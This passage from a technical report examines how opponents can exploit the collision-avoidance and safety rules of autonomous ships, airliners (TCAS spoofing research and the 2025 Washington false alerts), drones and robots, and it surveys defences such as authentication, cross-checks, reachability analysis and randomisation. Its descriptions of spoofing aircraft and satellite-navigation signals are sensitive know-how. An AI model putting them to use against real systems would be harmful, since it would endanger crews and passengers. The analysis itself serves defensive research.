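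The code requires a ship to be able to detect intruders, physical attacks and cyber interference, and to be at least as secure as a conventional ship. But none of the chapters on navigation, risk assessment, security or remote operation mentions an opponent who deliberately triggers a ship's collision avoidance. The required risk assessment must consider hazards within the ship's intended operating conditions, so a government could ask a shipowner to include such behaviour, but a shipowner could also overlook it.

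An opponent could also exploit the code's provisions on fallbacks. If a ship loses communications after a security incident, it must enter a suitable fallback state and remain there until it has a secure connection again. The fallback must avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, but the code sets no limit on how long it may last. If the fallback is to stop, someone who can interrupt communications can keep the ship from reaching port.

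Human control is probably the code's best protection against harassment. Every ship must have a human master, who may be ashore if nobody is on board, and someone must be able to override the navigation system immediately. A master watching from a remote centre could recognise that the same boat keeps coming back and decide what good seamanship requires. This depends on a working connection and enough staff. The code allows one centre to operate several ships, so an opponent who harassed many of them at once might overload its staff, much as a traffic-light outage in San Francisco overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

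## Aircraft and drones misled by false traffic and position signals

Most airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control so that it can catch controllers' mistakes. A pilot who gets a TCAS collision warning has seconds to react and almost always has to obey it.

### From signals to instructions

TCAS sends out radio queries, and nearby aircraft automatically reply with their identity and altitude. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate that aircraft's distance. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), TCAS then predicts how soon and how closely each one and its own aircraft will pass if both keep their present speed and direction. If both figures fall below set thresholds, the pilots get a traffic alert, which tells them to look out for the other aircraft.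 If the danger grows, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level, one 200 feet (61 m) above the other, and will meet in 25 seconds. TCAS on the lower aircraft allows five seconds for the pilots to react, which leaves 20 seconds to climb or descend about 500 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. Climbing would put the two aircraft 300 feet apart and descending would put them 700 feet apart, so TCAS selects a descent. It then selects the gentlest downward instruction that gives enough separation, which is 400 feet in Katz and colleagues' example. "Do not climb" would leave only 200 feet, so TCAS tells the pilots to descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

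If both aircraft have TCAS, the system with the lower identification number sets its direction first and sends the other a "do not climb" or "do not descend" message. This works between different manufacturers' equipment because all of it follows the same standard. A public booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains the logic. If each system picked a direction at random, they would pick the same one half the time. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS makes a collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft has it, and about 62 times less likely if both have it and both crews follow the instructions.

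In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted the aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS). All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*. Pilots must now follow a TCAS resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory (UK CAA, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*).

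The rule makes sense when the other aircraft exists, but anyone who can make a false aircraft appear can choose whether the real one climbs or descends. In the example above, moving the other aircraft from 200 feet above to 200 feet below would change the instruction from "descend" to "climb".

### False aircraft in the laboratory

Researchers had suspected for years that TCAS would accept false aircraft, because it cannot verify who is answering its queries. Raven's drones, and ships that rely on AIS, accept reported positions without checking them. But TCAS measures distance itself, so a false aircraft must also appear to be at a believable distance. In one earlier attempt, the false aircraft would have appeared at least 900 km away.

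Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, were the first to make certified TCAS equipment display false aircraft and issue resolution advisories against them. In 200 trials with a false aircraft that seemed very close, the advisory took up to 20 seconds to appear. The team also found that a forged command could stop TCAS from issuing resolution advisories at all.

The tests used real equipment, but they took place in a shielded enclosure with no other traffic, which favoured the attacker. Near a busy airport, an attacker would have to pick out one aircraft's signals among many and track its position precisely. The team estimates that an attack on an airliner at cruising speed would succeed about 80% of the time, but this figure combines laboratory timings with an assumed flight path. The assumed range is also less than half an airliner's normal cruising altitude,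 so the estimate cannot apply to a cruising airliner attacked from the ground.

The manufacturers the team contacted accepted the findings but saw no need to act themselves, because the weaknesses come from the standard used to have one aircraft climb and the other descend, and so affect any equipment that follows it.

### The official assessment

CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory on both weaknesses, *ICSA-25-021-01*, on 21 January 2025. The agency accepted that the attacks work in a laboratory but considered them unlikely elsewhere because they require very specific conditions. It knew of no case in which anyone had used them.

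The advisory rated the forged command as more severe, at 8.2 out of 10 compared with 6.1 for false aircraft. That ranking seems right, since pilots may notice a senseless instruction caused by false aircraft but are less likely to notice that a forged command has suppressed a real one. Newer equipment fully fixes the forged-command weakness, but the advisory lists no remedy for false aircraft.

One fix for the forged command is to upgrade to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, which European rules already allow on airliners, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). ACAS X looks up the best instruction in a table that engineers computed in advance, treating the other aircraft's movements as partly random to allow for uncertainty. This should reduce unnecessary alerts, but it does not allow for the possibility that the other aircraft doesn't exist. Longo and colleagues cite earlier simulations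 in which between 44% and 79% of attacks on ACAS X succeeded, and the victim aircraft strayed from their altitude by an average of 590 feet (180 m).

### Three hours of false alerts in Washington

On 1 March 2025, a month after a collision near Reagan airport in Washington killed 67 people, pilots approaching the airport began receiving instructions to descend to avoid an aircraft that nobody could see. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reports that over about three hours, eight aircraft received resolution advisories (instructions for avoiding a collision) and two more received only traffic alerts. Three crews broke off their landings.

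According to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), the FAA used measurements to trace the alerts to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had activated at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system within certain limits, but told congressional staff that the Secret Service had exceeded them and given no notice. Senator Ted Cruz blamed testing by the Secret Service and the Navy, and said the FAA had warned them against it. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that they caused the alerts "inadvertently".

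The Secret Service denied running such tests that day, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. Nearly a year later, Shepardson (2026), in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, still gave counter-drone testing as the cause, citing the FAA and Cruz. On this evidence, the alerts were an accident rather than an attempt to exploit TCAS.

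Longo and colleagues argue in their 2026 study that the event nevertheless looked like an attack. The intruder stayed at the same altitude all morning. Visibility was good, but no pilot saw it, and it did not appear on controllers' radar. The distances TCAS measured did not fit a stationary object, so either something was flying alongside each airliner in turn or a transmitter on the ground was producing false distances. The team considers the transmitter far more likely. They present this as evidence that TCAS has already been attacked, but acknowledge that finding a source does not establish who was behind it or why.

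Both explanations may be partly right. The team points out that a counter-drone system could in principle create false traffic to keep drones out of an area. If this one did, the deliberately created false aircraft had an unintended effect on airliners. Either way, the event weakens CISA's view that such alerts are unlikely outside a laboratory.

### Pilots who switched off the protection

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, tested how pilots respond to repeated false alerts. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 each flew a simulated half-hour flight, during which the researchers tried to trigger ten alerts with nonexistent aircraft. While the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, was giving full instructions, all but one of the pilots followed them. But 26 of the 30 eventually turned the system down or off, usually after four or five instructions.

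| TCAS setting at the end of the flight | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Traffic alerts and instructions | 4 |
| Traffic alerts only | 15 |
| Off (standby) | 11 |

Of the four pilots who left it fully on, three thought turning it down would be too risky, and the fourth did not know the simulator allowed it. Six pilots made extra manoeuvres to get away from the false traffic, and two returned to their departure airport.

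Turning the system down was a reasonable choice. If a pilot normally gets one genuine instruction in 700 hours of flying and then gets ten false ones in half an hour, only about one in 14,000 of the instructions on such a flight would be genuine. Each false one causes a climb or descent that could bring the aircraft closer to real traffic. However, a genuine instruction would look the same, and ignoring it could be fatal. If an aircraft with its instructions turned off counts as unequipped, Katz and colleagues' figures imply that turning them off on one of two equipped aircraft makes a collision between the two almost eight times as likely. That estimate is probably somewhat too high for the 15 pilots who kept their traffic alerts.

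Herding and paralysis exploit a protection while it is working. Repeated false triggers can also lead operators to remove the protection, leaving them exposed to real dangers. One pilot called this a "crying wolf" effect. In the same study, false warnings that the aircraft was too close to the ground had a similar effect. Twenty pilots abandoned their first landing because of the warning, and 11 of them switched the warning system off on their second approach.

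The experiment was harsher than most real attacks would be, because ten alerts on one flight would require an attacker who could cover a large area. The false traffic near Reagan airport affected each aircraft only briefly. The pilots also flew alone on generic controls, and a second pilot might have helped them work out what was wrong. They knew the study was about cyberattacks, which may have made them quicker to distrust TCAS. Still, all 30 said they would have done the same in a real aircraft.

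### Drones that think they are at an airport

Most consumer drones use satellite navigation to determine their position. Geofencing software compares that position with a stored map of no-fly zones, such as the area around an airport. If the drone is inside a zone, the software may prevent it from taking off, or make it land if it is already in the air. A false position can trigger this rule anywhere, even if the map is accurate and the rule is sensible.

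In 2016, people near the Kremlin noticed that their phones placed them at Vnukovo airport, almost 30 km away. The usual explanation is that someone was transmitting false satellite-navigation signals to keep drones away, because a drone whose navigation system places it at an airport will land or not take off. Russian officials do not appear to have confirmed this. The phone readings are good evidence of the false positions, but they don't show whether the signals stopped any drones. As in Washington, the signals also affected people who had nothing to do with drones.

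DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, removed its mandatory geofencing in the United States in January 2025. The geofencing had blocked flights in many restricted areas, but pilots now get a warning that they can dismiss. DJI said it had introduced geofencing voluntarily, before regulators had rules for small drones, and that the FAA now requires drones to broadcast their identity. It also said that responsibility should rest with the pilot, and that a similar change in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk.

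The change makes false signals less effective, because a pilot who can see the drone can dismiss a warning about an airport 30 km away, though DJI did not list this among its reasons. But a careless pilot can dismiss a correct warning just as easily. Days before DJI announced the change, a drone had damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. An autonomous delivery drone has no pilot watching it, so its operator would have to decide in advance when it may ignore its map.

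### What authentication would fix

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. If every aircraft used it, an outsider could no longer invent an aircraft or forge a command from the ground.

Authentication would be difficult to introduce because TCAS has to accept any correctly addressed message, and older equipment will remain in use for decades. Until every aircraft has been upgraded, TCAS must also react to those that cannot authenticate themselves, so an attacker could pretend to be one of them. The false aircraft near Reagan airport looked to TCAS like one with older equipment. Ignoring such aircraft would defeat the attack, but it would also remove the protection against collisions with real aircraft that have not been upgraded.

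As with robots and ships, authentication does not prevent a genuine sender from mistakenly reporting the wrong position. An attacker can also record authentic satellite navigation signals and retransmit them. Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate some of their navigation data, which makes signals harder to forge but does not by itself rule out a delayed copy of a real one. Authentication also does not help when an attacker jams the signals.

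### What cross-checks would fix

A cross-check compares a message with something the receiver can measure for itself. An airliner can add one without waiting for other aircraft to do the same. Longo and colleagues consider two cross-checks the most promising for TCAS. One compares an aircraft's reported altitude with the direction its signal comes from, which would expose a false aircraft reported overhead if its signal came from the ground. The other checks whether the sender is approaching as fast as it appears to be.

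Neither check will be perfect, and rejecting real traffic is far worse than accepting false traffic. If each aircraft's check wrongly rejected 1% of real traffic, independently of the other's, a collision between two equipped aircraft would become about 14% more likely, under the same risk estimates as before. That increase may be too large to accept for protection against an attack that has rarely if ever happened. It might be safer to keep issuing the instruction but mark the other aircraft as unverified, so that the crew and controllers know early on that something may be wrong.

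Controllers could also estimate the transmitter's location from data that aircraft already broadcast during some resolution advisories, as Longo and colleagues propose in their 2026 study. In simulations of the type of attack they consider most plausible, the median error was 855 m. They calculate that two encounters near Reagan airport would have narrowed the search to about 4.3 km² within an hour, but that area has only a 33% chance of containing the transmitter. An area with a 95% chance would be about 32 km², assuming normally distributed errors. The estimate is still useful to investigators, but it does not help the first crews to receive a false instruction.

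The simplest check for a drone is whether it could have reached its new position. At 15 m/s, flying from the Kremlin to Vnukovo takes about half an hour, so if its reported position makes that jump in a second, the drone can reject the reading. The check doesn't work if the false position drifts slowly, or if the drone was switched on after the false signals began and has no earlier position to compare. A camera or motion sensors may help in both cases, but they add cost and weight.

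A drone that detects a false position signal still needs another way to determine its true position. If it has none, it has to use its fallback, which is usually to hover or land. An attacker can therefore stop the drone from finishing its flight even when the drone rejects the false position.

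## Safety rules computed against a worst-case opponent

Authentication and cross-checks can help a system ignore an aircraft that does not exist, but they don't protect it from a real one that someone flies straight at it. To guarantee safety against a real aircraft, engineers have to assume physical limits on the opponent, such as its maximum acceleration, and then calculate how much room the system needs. The standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, treats collision avoidance as a game against a worst-case opponent that knows the system's avoidance rule and uses its full physical ability to cause a collision. The solution identifies every state from which that opponent can force one.

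### Collision avoidance as a game

The state x contains everything needed to predict the motion, usually the positions and velocities of both craft. A function l(x) measures how far apart they are beyond the minimum distance, so it is positive while they keep that distance and negative once they break it. One violation is enough to fail, so the result of an encounter is the smallest value that l reaches. The system tries to make this result as large as possible, and the opponent tries to make it as small as possible. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, write the outcome of perfect play on both sides as

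V(x, t) = inf_d sup_u min l(x(τ)), for τ between t and T.

Here u is the system's control, d is the opponent's strategy and T is the end of the period considered, while "inf" and "sup" are the lowest and highest results the two sides can achieve. The value function, V, is positive when the system can keep its distance whatever the opponent does, and zero or negative when the opponent can force a violation. The unsafe set therefore includes states where the craft are still far apart but it is already too late to stop.

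A computer finds V by working backwards. At the end of the period, V equals l. A moment earlier, it is the smaller of the current l and the best value the system can still secure. In continuous time this becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation,

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d), l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

The function f describes how the state changes, and ∇V describes how V varies with the state, so ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes during the motion. The system chooses u to maximize this rate, and the opponent chooses d to minimize it. The term l(x) − V ensures that a violation still counts if the craft move apart afterwards.

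The solution also gives the system's best control in every state. A safety filter needs to impose that control only at the edge of the unsafe set and can leave the planner's commands unchanged elsewhere. Engineers usually have to design a control barrier function for each system, whereas this calculation produces the score.

### A stopping-distance example

Suppose a drone and an intruder are closing at 4 m/s. The drone can accelerate away at a = 3 m/s², and the intruder can accelerate towards it at up to b. If both do their utmost, their closing speed v falls at the rate a − b, and the gap shrinks by v²/(2(a − b)) before it starts to grow again. For a gap r, the value function is therefore

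V = r − v²/(2(a − b)).

This satisfies the equation because the shrinking gap lowers V at the rate v, and the falling closing speed raises V at the same rate.

| Intruder's acceleration b | Room the drone needs | Time until the gap stops shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 2.7 m | 1.3 s |
| 1 m/s² | 4 m | 2 s |
| 2 m/s² | 8 m | 4 s |
| 3 m/s² | No distance is enough | Never |

In the last row, the closing speed never falls, so the drones collide no matter how far apart they start. If they start 400 m apart, they collide after 100 seconds.

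A drone needs three times as much distance to protect itself against an intruder that can accelerate at 2 m/s² as against one that can only coast. The intruder benefits even if it never accelerates, because coasting towards the drone at 4 m/s triggers the evasion at 8 m instead of 2.7 m. If it can approach from any side, it can deny the drone nine times as much area. Doubling the closing speed to 8 m/s makes every distance in the table four times as long.

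The calculation also has to cover a long enough period. With b = 2, the gap shrinks by only 3.5 m in the first second, so a calculation that covered just that second would treat a gap of 4 m as safe, when the drone needs 8 m.

### Why publishing the rule does not weaken the guarantee

The game already gives the opponent more information than most real opponents have. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the opponent can take the system's input into account at every instant and adapt its own. The calculation therefore already allows for an opponent who has read the rule and knows what the drone is about to do.

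Predicting the drone's later moves does not help the opponent either. At the edge of the unsafe set, the rule picks an action that keeps V from falling whatever the opponent does at that moment. In the example, the intruder may know that the drone will accelerate away at 3 m/s², but the intruder still cannot accelerate at more than b.

But the guarantee covers only collisions. If the rule is published, an intruder also knows exactly where the drone will begin to evade, and can use this to herd it or make it waste its battery.

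### Evasion rules for two satellites

Hui, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance*, applied the method to two satellites in the same circular orbit, about 500 km up, one controlled and the other with unknown intentions. The model has four state variables, two for relative position and two for relative velocity, and omits motion perpendicular to the orbital plane. The controlled satellite can accelerate at up to 0.1 m/s² along each of two axes, and the other at up to 0.05 m/s². The unsafe region is a circle around the other satellite. Its radius is a minimum separation set by the US communications regulator, though the paper doesn't give the figure.

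The controlled satellite has three modes: normal work, evasion and return. It starts evading when it reaches the edge of the unsafe set, starts to return once it has enough clearance, and resumes normal work when it is back in position and almost stationary. In the example, that means within 50 m of a point 1,000 m along the orbit from the other satellite, with a relative speed of at most 0.01 m/s along each axis.

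If we ignore orbital effects, the stopping-distance formula implies that, under these limits, a satellite closing at 1 m/s needs roughly 10 m of room beyond the minimum separation, compared with 5 m if the other satellite could not accelerate. A satellite that coasted in at that speed would still trigger the evasion at 10 m. Stopping the approach would then use 1 m/s of velocity change, a twentieth of the fuel limit for the inspection craft described earlier. Hui and colleagues treat fuel as secondary during evasion, so their rule does not discourage forced manoeuvres.

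All the results are numerical, and the published plots do not show the most important one. They show the states from which the satellite can return to its position after an evasion, calculated with no opponent at all. The paper describes how to compute the unsafe set against a worst-case opponent but does not plot it. (Its printed formula for the value function also has the two players' aims reversed, although the text makes the intention clear.)

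The guarantee applies to the best control found by the calculation, but the satellite evades by using a simpler feedback law to carry out one of four standard escapes. Hui and colleagues do not show that these escapes work from every state outside the unsafe set. Two of them, speeding up and braking along the orbit without changing altitude, work only briefly unless the satellite also thrusts up or down.

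The most important assumption is that the other satellite has half the thrust. In Iskender's simulated pursuits, the inspector could accelerate twice as hard as its target, and no starting distance would be safe indefinitely against such an inspector.

### When the assumed limits are wrong

If the drone's designers assume b = 1 and the intruder can reach b = 2, the drone starts to flee at a distance of 4 m, but it needs 8 m. The intruder hits it 1.2 seconds later at 2.8 m/s, even though the drone follows its rule.

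Small errors are easier to tolerate. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) trained safety filters with various built-in margins, then made the simulated pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filters were designed for. Collision rates stayed about level until the error matched the margin, then rose. A margin of 0.1 could therefore handle a pursuer about 10% faster and an evader about 10% slower than expected, but it also made the unsafe set less accurate.

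Changing the limit b during an encounter is also risky. A drone might store one rule for calm air and another for places where a tailwind helps the intruder. At a gap of 5 m, the drone is safe under the rule for b = 1, but if the wind raises b to 2, it needs 8 m. *From Space to Time* (2025) points out that each stored rule assumes its own limit will last, so switching between rules does not guarantee safety.

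Designers could avoid these failures by assuming a very capable opponent, but then the system would get less done. In *LEAP-CBF*, Yu and Fan (2026) simulated a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s crossing a crowd that moved at 0.9 m/s and sometimes swerved towards it. The robot collided too often when its safety filter assumed small disturbances, and often failed to get across when the filter assumed large ones.

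A method proposed by So and colleagues assumes a limit on the opponent's total effort instead of its strength at any one moment. It scores each state by the least effort an opponent would need to cause a collision while the robot follows a fixed fallback. In the drone example, suppose the intruder can add at most 2 m/s to its speed in total, however hard it accelerates. The worst case is that it adds all 2 m/s at once, so the drone needs (4 + 2)²/(2 × 3) = 6 m. This is less than the 8 m needed when b = 2, and it does not change even if the intruder accelerates far harder than 3 m/s².

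A limit on total effort suits satellites, which have little fuel, better than a person on foot, who can follow a robot for hours. In the crowd simulation, this filter balanced safety and progress better than any of the others tested. It also did best on a real four-legged robot avoiding a small drone that kept turning towards it. However, the guarantee applies only to the exact score, and the robots used a learned approximation of it.

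Poor measurements can undermine the rule even if the limits are right. Paudel and Borquez simulated a chase in which the evader could only estimate the pursuer's position, with deliberately large sensor errors. Collisions occurred in 25–31% of runs without a filter and in 24–30% with a standard one, which usually reacted too late. A filter that allowed for the uncertainty reduced collisions to 0.1–2.5% of runs, but its unsafe set covered 14 to 37 times the area of the standard filter's, and it intervened in at least 91% of runs. An opponent who can degrade a system's sensors may therefore greatly enlarge the area in which the system has to react.

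### Several opponents at once

A robot that is safe from each of two opponents separately may not be safe from both together. Suppose it must keep 2 m away from people who can move as fast as it can. If one person starts 3 m away and chases it across open ground, the robot can keep the gap at 3 m by running directly away. With one person 3 m to its left and another 3 m to its right, it cannot run directly away from both. Its most balanced choice is to leave at right angles to the line between them. If both keep running straight at it, each gap shrinks towards 1.5 m, which breaks the rule.

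The two pursuers still never catch the robot. According to *k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas* (2011), an evader can escape unless it starts inside the shape formed by stretching a band around its pursuers. Two pursuers form only a line, so catching the robot on open ground takes at least three. *A Leapfrog Strategy for Pursuit-Evasion in a Polygonal Environment* (2014) cites the converse result, that an evader that starts inside the shape can be caught. The children who formed a ring around Robovie had put it inside such a shape.

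An opponent can also use one system's avoidance to endanger another. In a simulation in *DeepReach* (2020), a single pursuer could force two evaders to collide with each other from certain starting positions, even when both did their best to avoid it. Evaders may also endanger each other without a pursuer. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (2016) describes three simulated vehicles that each avoided only the neighbour posing the greatest danger. Each correction brought them closer together until they were in one another's danger zones. To rule this out, the calculation has to treat all the vehicles, including any pursuer, as players in a single game, and the computation required grows quickly as vehicles are added.

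### The cost of computation

The usual method divides each state variable into steps and stores V for every combination. With 100 steps per variable and 4 bytes per value, the four-variable satellite problem takes 400 megabytes. Six variables take 4 terabytes, and the nine needed for three simple vehicles take 4 million terabytes. *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (Bui, Monckton and Chen, 2025) puts the practical limit at six or seven variables, while a full model of two quadcopters has 24.

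To make the problem manageable, Bui and colleagues reduced its 24 variables to nine, then split these into a horizontal game with six and a vertical game with three. They modelled the intruding quadcopter as able to change velocity instantly, which overstates its abilities and so makes the defender's guarantee conservative. The defending quadcopter caught the intruder in a physics simulator.

Neural networks can handle larger problems by learning to approximate V instead of storing every value. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, learned value functions with up to 80 variables, and their filter kept a small radio-controlled car from colliding in real time.

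But the approximation can be wrong in either direction, and the guarantee fails if it marks an unsafe state as safe. Givens and colleagues started simulated chases from states that an exact calculation had confirmed as safe. With a standard learned filter, 4.6% ended in a collision. Their more cautious training method reduced this to zero in a three-variable chase, but only from 9.8% to 7.8% in a six-variable version with a stronger pursuer. Publishing a learned rule is riskier than publishing an exact one because an opponent could search the network for states it wrongly treats as safe.

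### Whether the system can still reach its goal

Reach-avoid games ask whether a system can reach its goal without breaking a safety constraint on the way. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, applied the idea to two aircraft that had to avoid each other and still meet their schedules in wind. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, extended it to goals and constraints that change over time. They score a journey as

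min over τ of max{ q(x(τ)), max over s ≤ τ of g(x(s)) }.

Here q is zero or negative when the system is at its goal, and g is zero or negative while it satisfies its safety constraints. The score is zero or negative only if the system is at its goal at some time τ and has broken no constraint up to then. The system now minimizes the score and the opponent maximizes it, the reverse of the collision game.

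If it makes no difference which side commits to its move first, then from every starting state either the system can reach the goal safely whatever the opponent does, or the opponent can prevent it from doing so. In the second case, no rule can guarantee both safety and progress.

This can easily happen at a doorway. Suppose a robot is 30 m from a door, moves at 1.5 m/s and must stay 2 m away from people. It needs 20 seconds to reach the door. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 28 m in that time, so anyone who starts within 30 m of the door can be within 2 m of it when the robot arrives. If they stay there, the robot cannot get through without breaking its rule, whether the rule is public or secret.

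A second door can change the result. If it is 30 m from the robot and 60 m from the person standing at the first door, the robot reaches it in 20 seconds, while the person needs about 41 seconds to block it. The robot can then guarantee both safety and progress under the same safety constraint. If it knew which states allow this guarantee, it could also choose another route or ask for help before it got stuck.

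### Checking a car's commands against its mission

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds a check on mission progress to a simulated car. The mission consists of checkpoints, a destination, areas the car must not enter and a limited fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, a monitor predicts the next few steps. It accepts the command only if the car would remain safe and could still complete the mission. Otherwise, it substitutes a cautious fallback. For example, the monitor rejects a command to skip a checkpoint even if the road is clear.

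The team gave the car faulty commands in 108 runs for each type of monitor.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Restricted-area violations per run | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0.31 | 0 |
| Predicts safety only | 48% | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| Checks the mission's current state | 44% | 0.29 | 30.3 |
| Predicts safety and mission | 73% | 0.15 | 5.4 |

The monitor that checked only the current state intervened most often, but usually too late to save the mission. Looking one step ahead was also not enough. The full monitor completed 52% of missions when it looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead.

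In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. These figures are uncertain because the success rates reported for those runs are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each setting was run only a few times.

The study tested random faults, so it does not show how well the monitor would work against an opponent. The monitor might stop something like the hospital visitor's errand, if it could predict the outcome. It would be less useful against someone who blocked every route, because no command would lead to the destination. The monitor would reject them all and leave the car in its fallback, which is to slow down and stay in its lane. Even with random faults, the fallback was the weak point. The car used it in all 30 of the failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, and in 24 of them it also failed to drive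 safely.

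## Limits on giving way, randomised responses and penalties for abuse

In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Cryptographers still follow one of them, Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Another rule was that keys should be easy to change. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) concludes from these two rules that a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily, because any secret can become a point of failure.

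By this standard, a safety rule makes a poor secret. An operator cannot easily change the distance that thousands of robots keep from people, and the intruder in the worked example learned it from a single approach. The secret should be something that the system can replace often and that endangers no one if disclosed. The result of a random choice meets both conditions, as long as every possible result is safe.

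### Random choices among safe actions

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two corridors, and someone who wants to delay it can block only one. Corridor A takes 2 minutes and corridor B takes 3. Meeting the blockade costs an extra 12 minutes in A and 8 in B, where the robot can turn round more easily. If the robot takes A with probability p, an average trip lasts

3 + 11p minutes if the opponent blocks A, or

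11 − 9p minutes if the opponent blocks B.

The two are equal when p = 0.4. With any other value, one of the blockades would delay the robot longer.

| Robot's rule | Average trip, nobody in the way | Average trip, opponent knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 2.0 min | 14.0 min |
| Always take B | 3.0 min | 11.0 min |
| Take A 40% of the time and B 60% | 2.6 min | 7.4 min |

Knowing the odds does not help the opponent, because both blockades now delay the robot equally on average. Only knowing the draw for the next trip would help, and the robot can make that draw just before it leaves and use it only once. The drawback is that when nobody is in the way, an average trip takes 36 seconds longer than necessary.

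Police and security services use similar reasoning to plan patrols. In a security game, a defender with too few guards chooses the probability of guarding each target, and an attacker who has studied those probabilities picks the target with the best expected payoff. If the defender guards a target with probability c, that payoff is

cG + (1 − c)U,

where G is the attacker's payoff when the target has a guard and U is the payoff when it has none. The defender then looks for the probabilities that give the best result against an attacker who responds this way.

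A defender may not know whether the attacker has been watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) proves that, in a large class of these games, the best probabilities against an attacker who has seen them are also a sound choice against one who has not. The proof requires that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it, and the result can fail if the attacker can strike several targets at once. The robot has a similar weakness, since two people can block both corridors.

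Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) describe in *AI for Social Impact* how this theory has worked in practice. Police at Los Angeles airport used randomised patrols for ten years from 2007, and seizures of guns and drugs rose after the patrols began, though other changes could have caused the rise. The best evidence comes from a 21-day trial on the Los Angeles rail system in 2013, in which patrols planned with a security game caught significantly more fare evaders than the usual patrols. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that defenders did better when their model allowed for attackers who make mistakes.

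The first version of the rail patrols failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, so they could not follow their schedules. A robot could have the same trouble if a closed corridor left it with only one route. There appears to be no comparable field trial with robots or vehicles.

A safety filter also leaves room for random choices. For the robot that must keep 2 m away, with α = 1 per second and an intruder approaching at 1 m/s, the filter limits how fast the gap may shrink but does not restrict sideways movement. At 1 m/s, the robot can choose any direction within the following angle of straight back.

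| Gap | Safe directions, to either side of straight back |
|---|---|
| 4.00 m | Up to 120° |
| 3.00 m | Up to 80° |
| 2.50 m | Up to 57° |
| 2.21 m | Up to 37° |
| 2.00 m | Straight back only |

A robot that picks a random direction when an intruder is 3 m away is hard to herd to a particular spot. At 2 m it has no choice of direction, so it has to randomise before then. Randomness does not stop the intruder from clearing the robot out of a corridor, because every safe direction at 3 m or less leads away from the intruder.

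Satellites can sometimes choose at random between speeding up and slowing down, because either can shift them equally far along their orbits for the same fuel. Ships and airliners have less freedom to randomise because others rely on knowing which way they will turn.

An adversary can observe the result of a random draw once the system acts on it. Suppose a robot moving at 1.5 m/s has to turn towards one of two doors when it is 15 m away. It arrives ten seconds later, by which time someone walking at 1.4 m/s has covered 14 m. A person who waits midway between the doors can therefore get within 2 m of either one in time, even if they are 32 m apart. Such information does not always help, though. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020) cites two models in which an attacker could know when a patrol was near, and the attacker gained from this in only one.

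An opponent can also try again. If the robot goes left half the time, an intruder who wants it to go left needs two approaches on average. The robot could stick to its first random choice for a few minutes, but then the intruder would know which way it would go.

### When a random choice is dangerous

The worst random outcome in the corridor example is a delay for the robot, but in Sequential Chicken, where each side sometimes refuses to yield, it is a crash, and the victim may be someone who never tried to exploit the car.

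Random routes also limit the delay no matter what the opponent believes, whereas a random threat works only if pedestrians believe it. A system should therefore randomise only among actions that satisfy its safety constraints.

### A limit on how much one party can take

An intruder who can keep trying will eventually get the result they want unless the system changes its response. A cap limits how much time, fuel or distance the system gives up to one party. Once the system reaches the cap, it still keeps a safe distance from that party, but it stops waiting and takes another route, withdraws or calls a human.

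Suppose someone is standing in a robot's way, and a detour would take an extra 3 minutes. The robot does not know how long the person will stay.

| Robot's rule | Time lost if the person leaves after 30 seconds | Time lost if the person stays for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wait as long as it takes | 0.5 min | 60 min |
| Wait up to 3 minutes, then detour | 0.5 min | 6 min |
| Wait up to 1 minute, then detour | 0.5 min | 4 min |
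| Detour at once | 3 min | 3 min |

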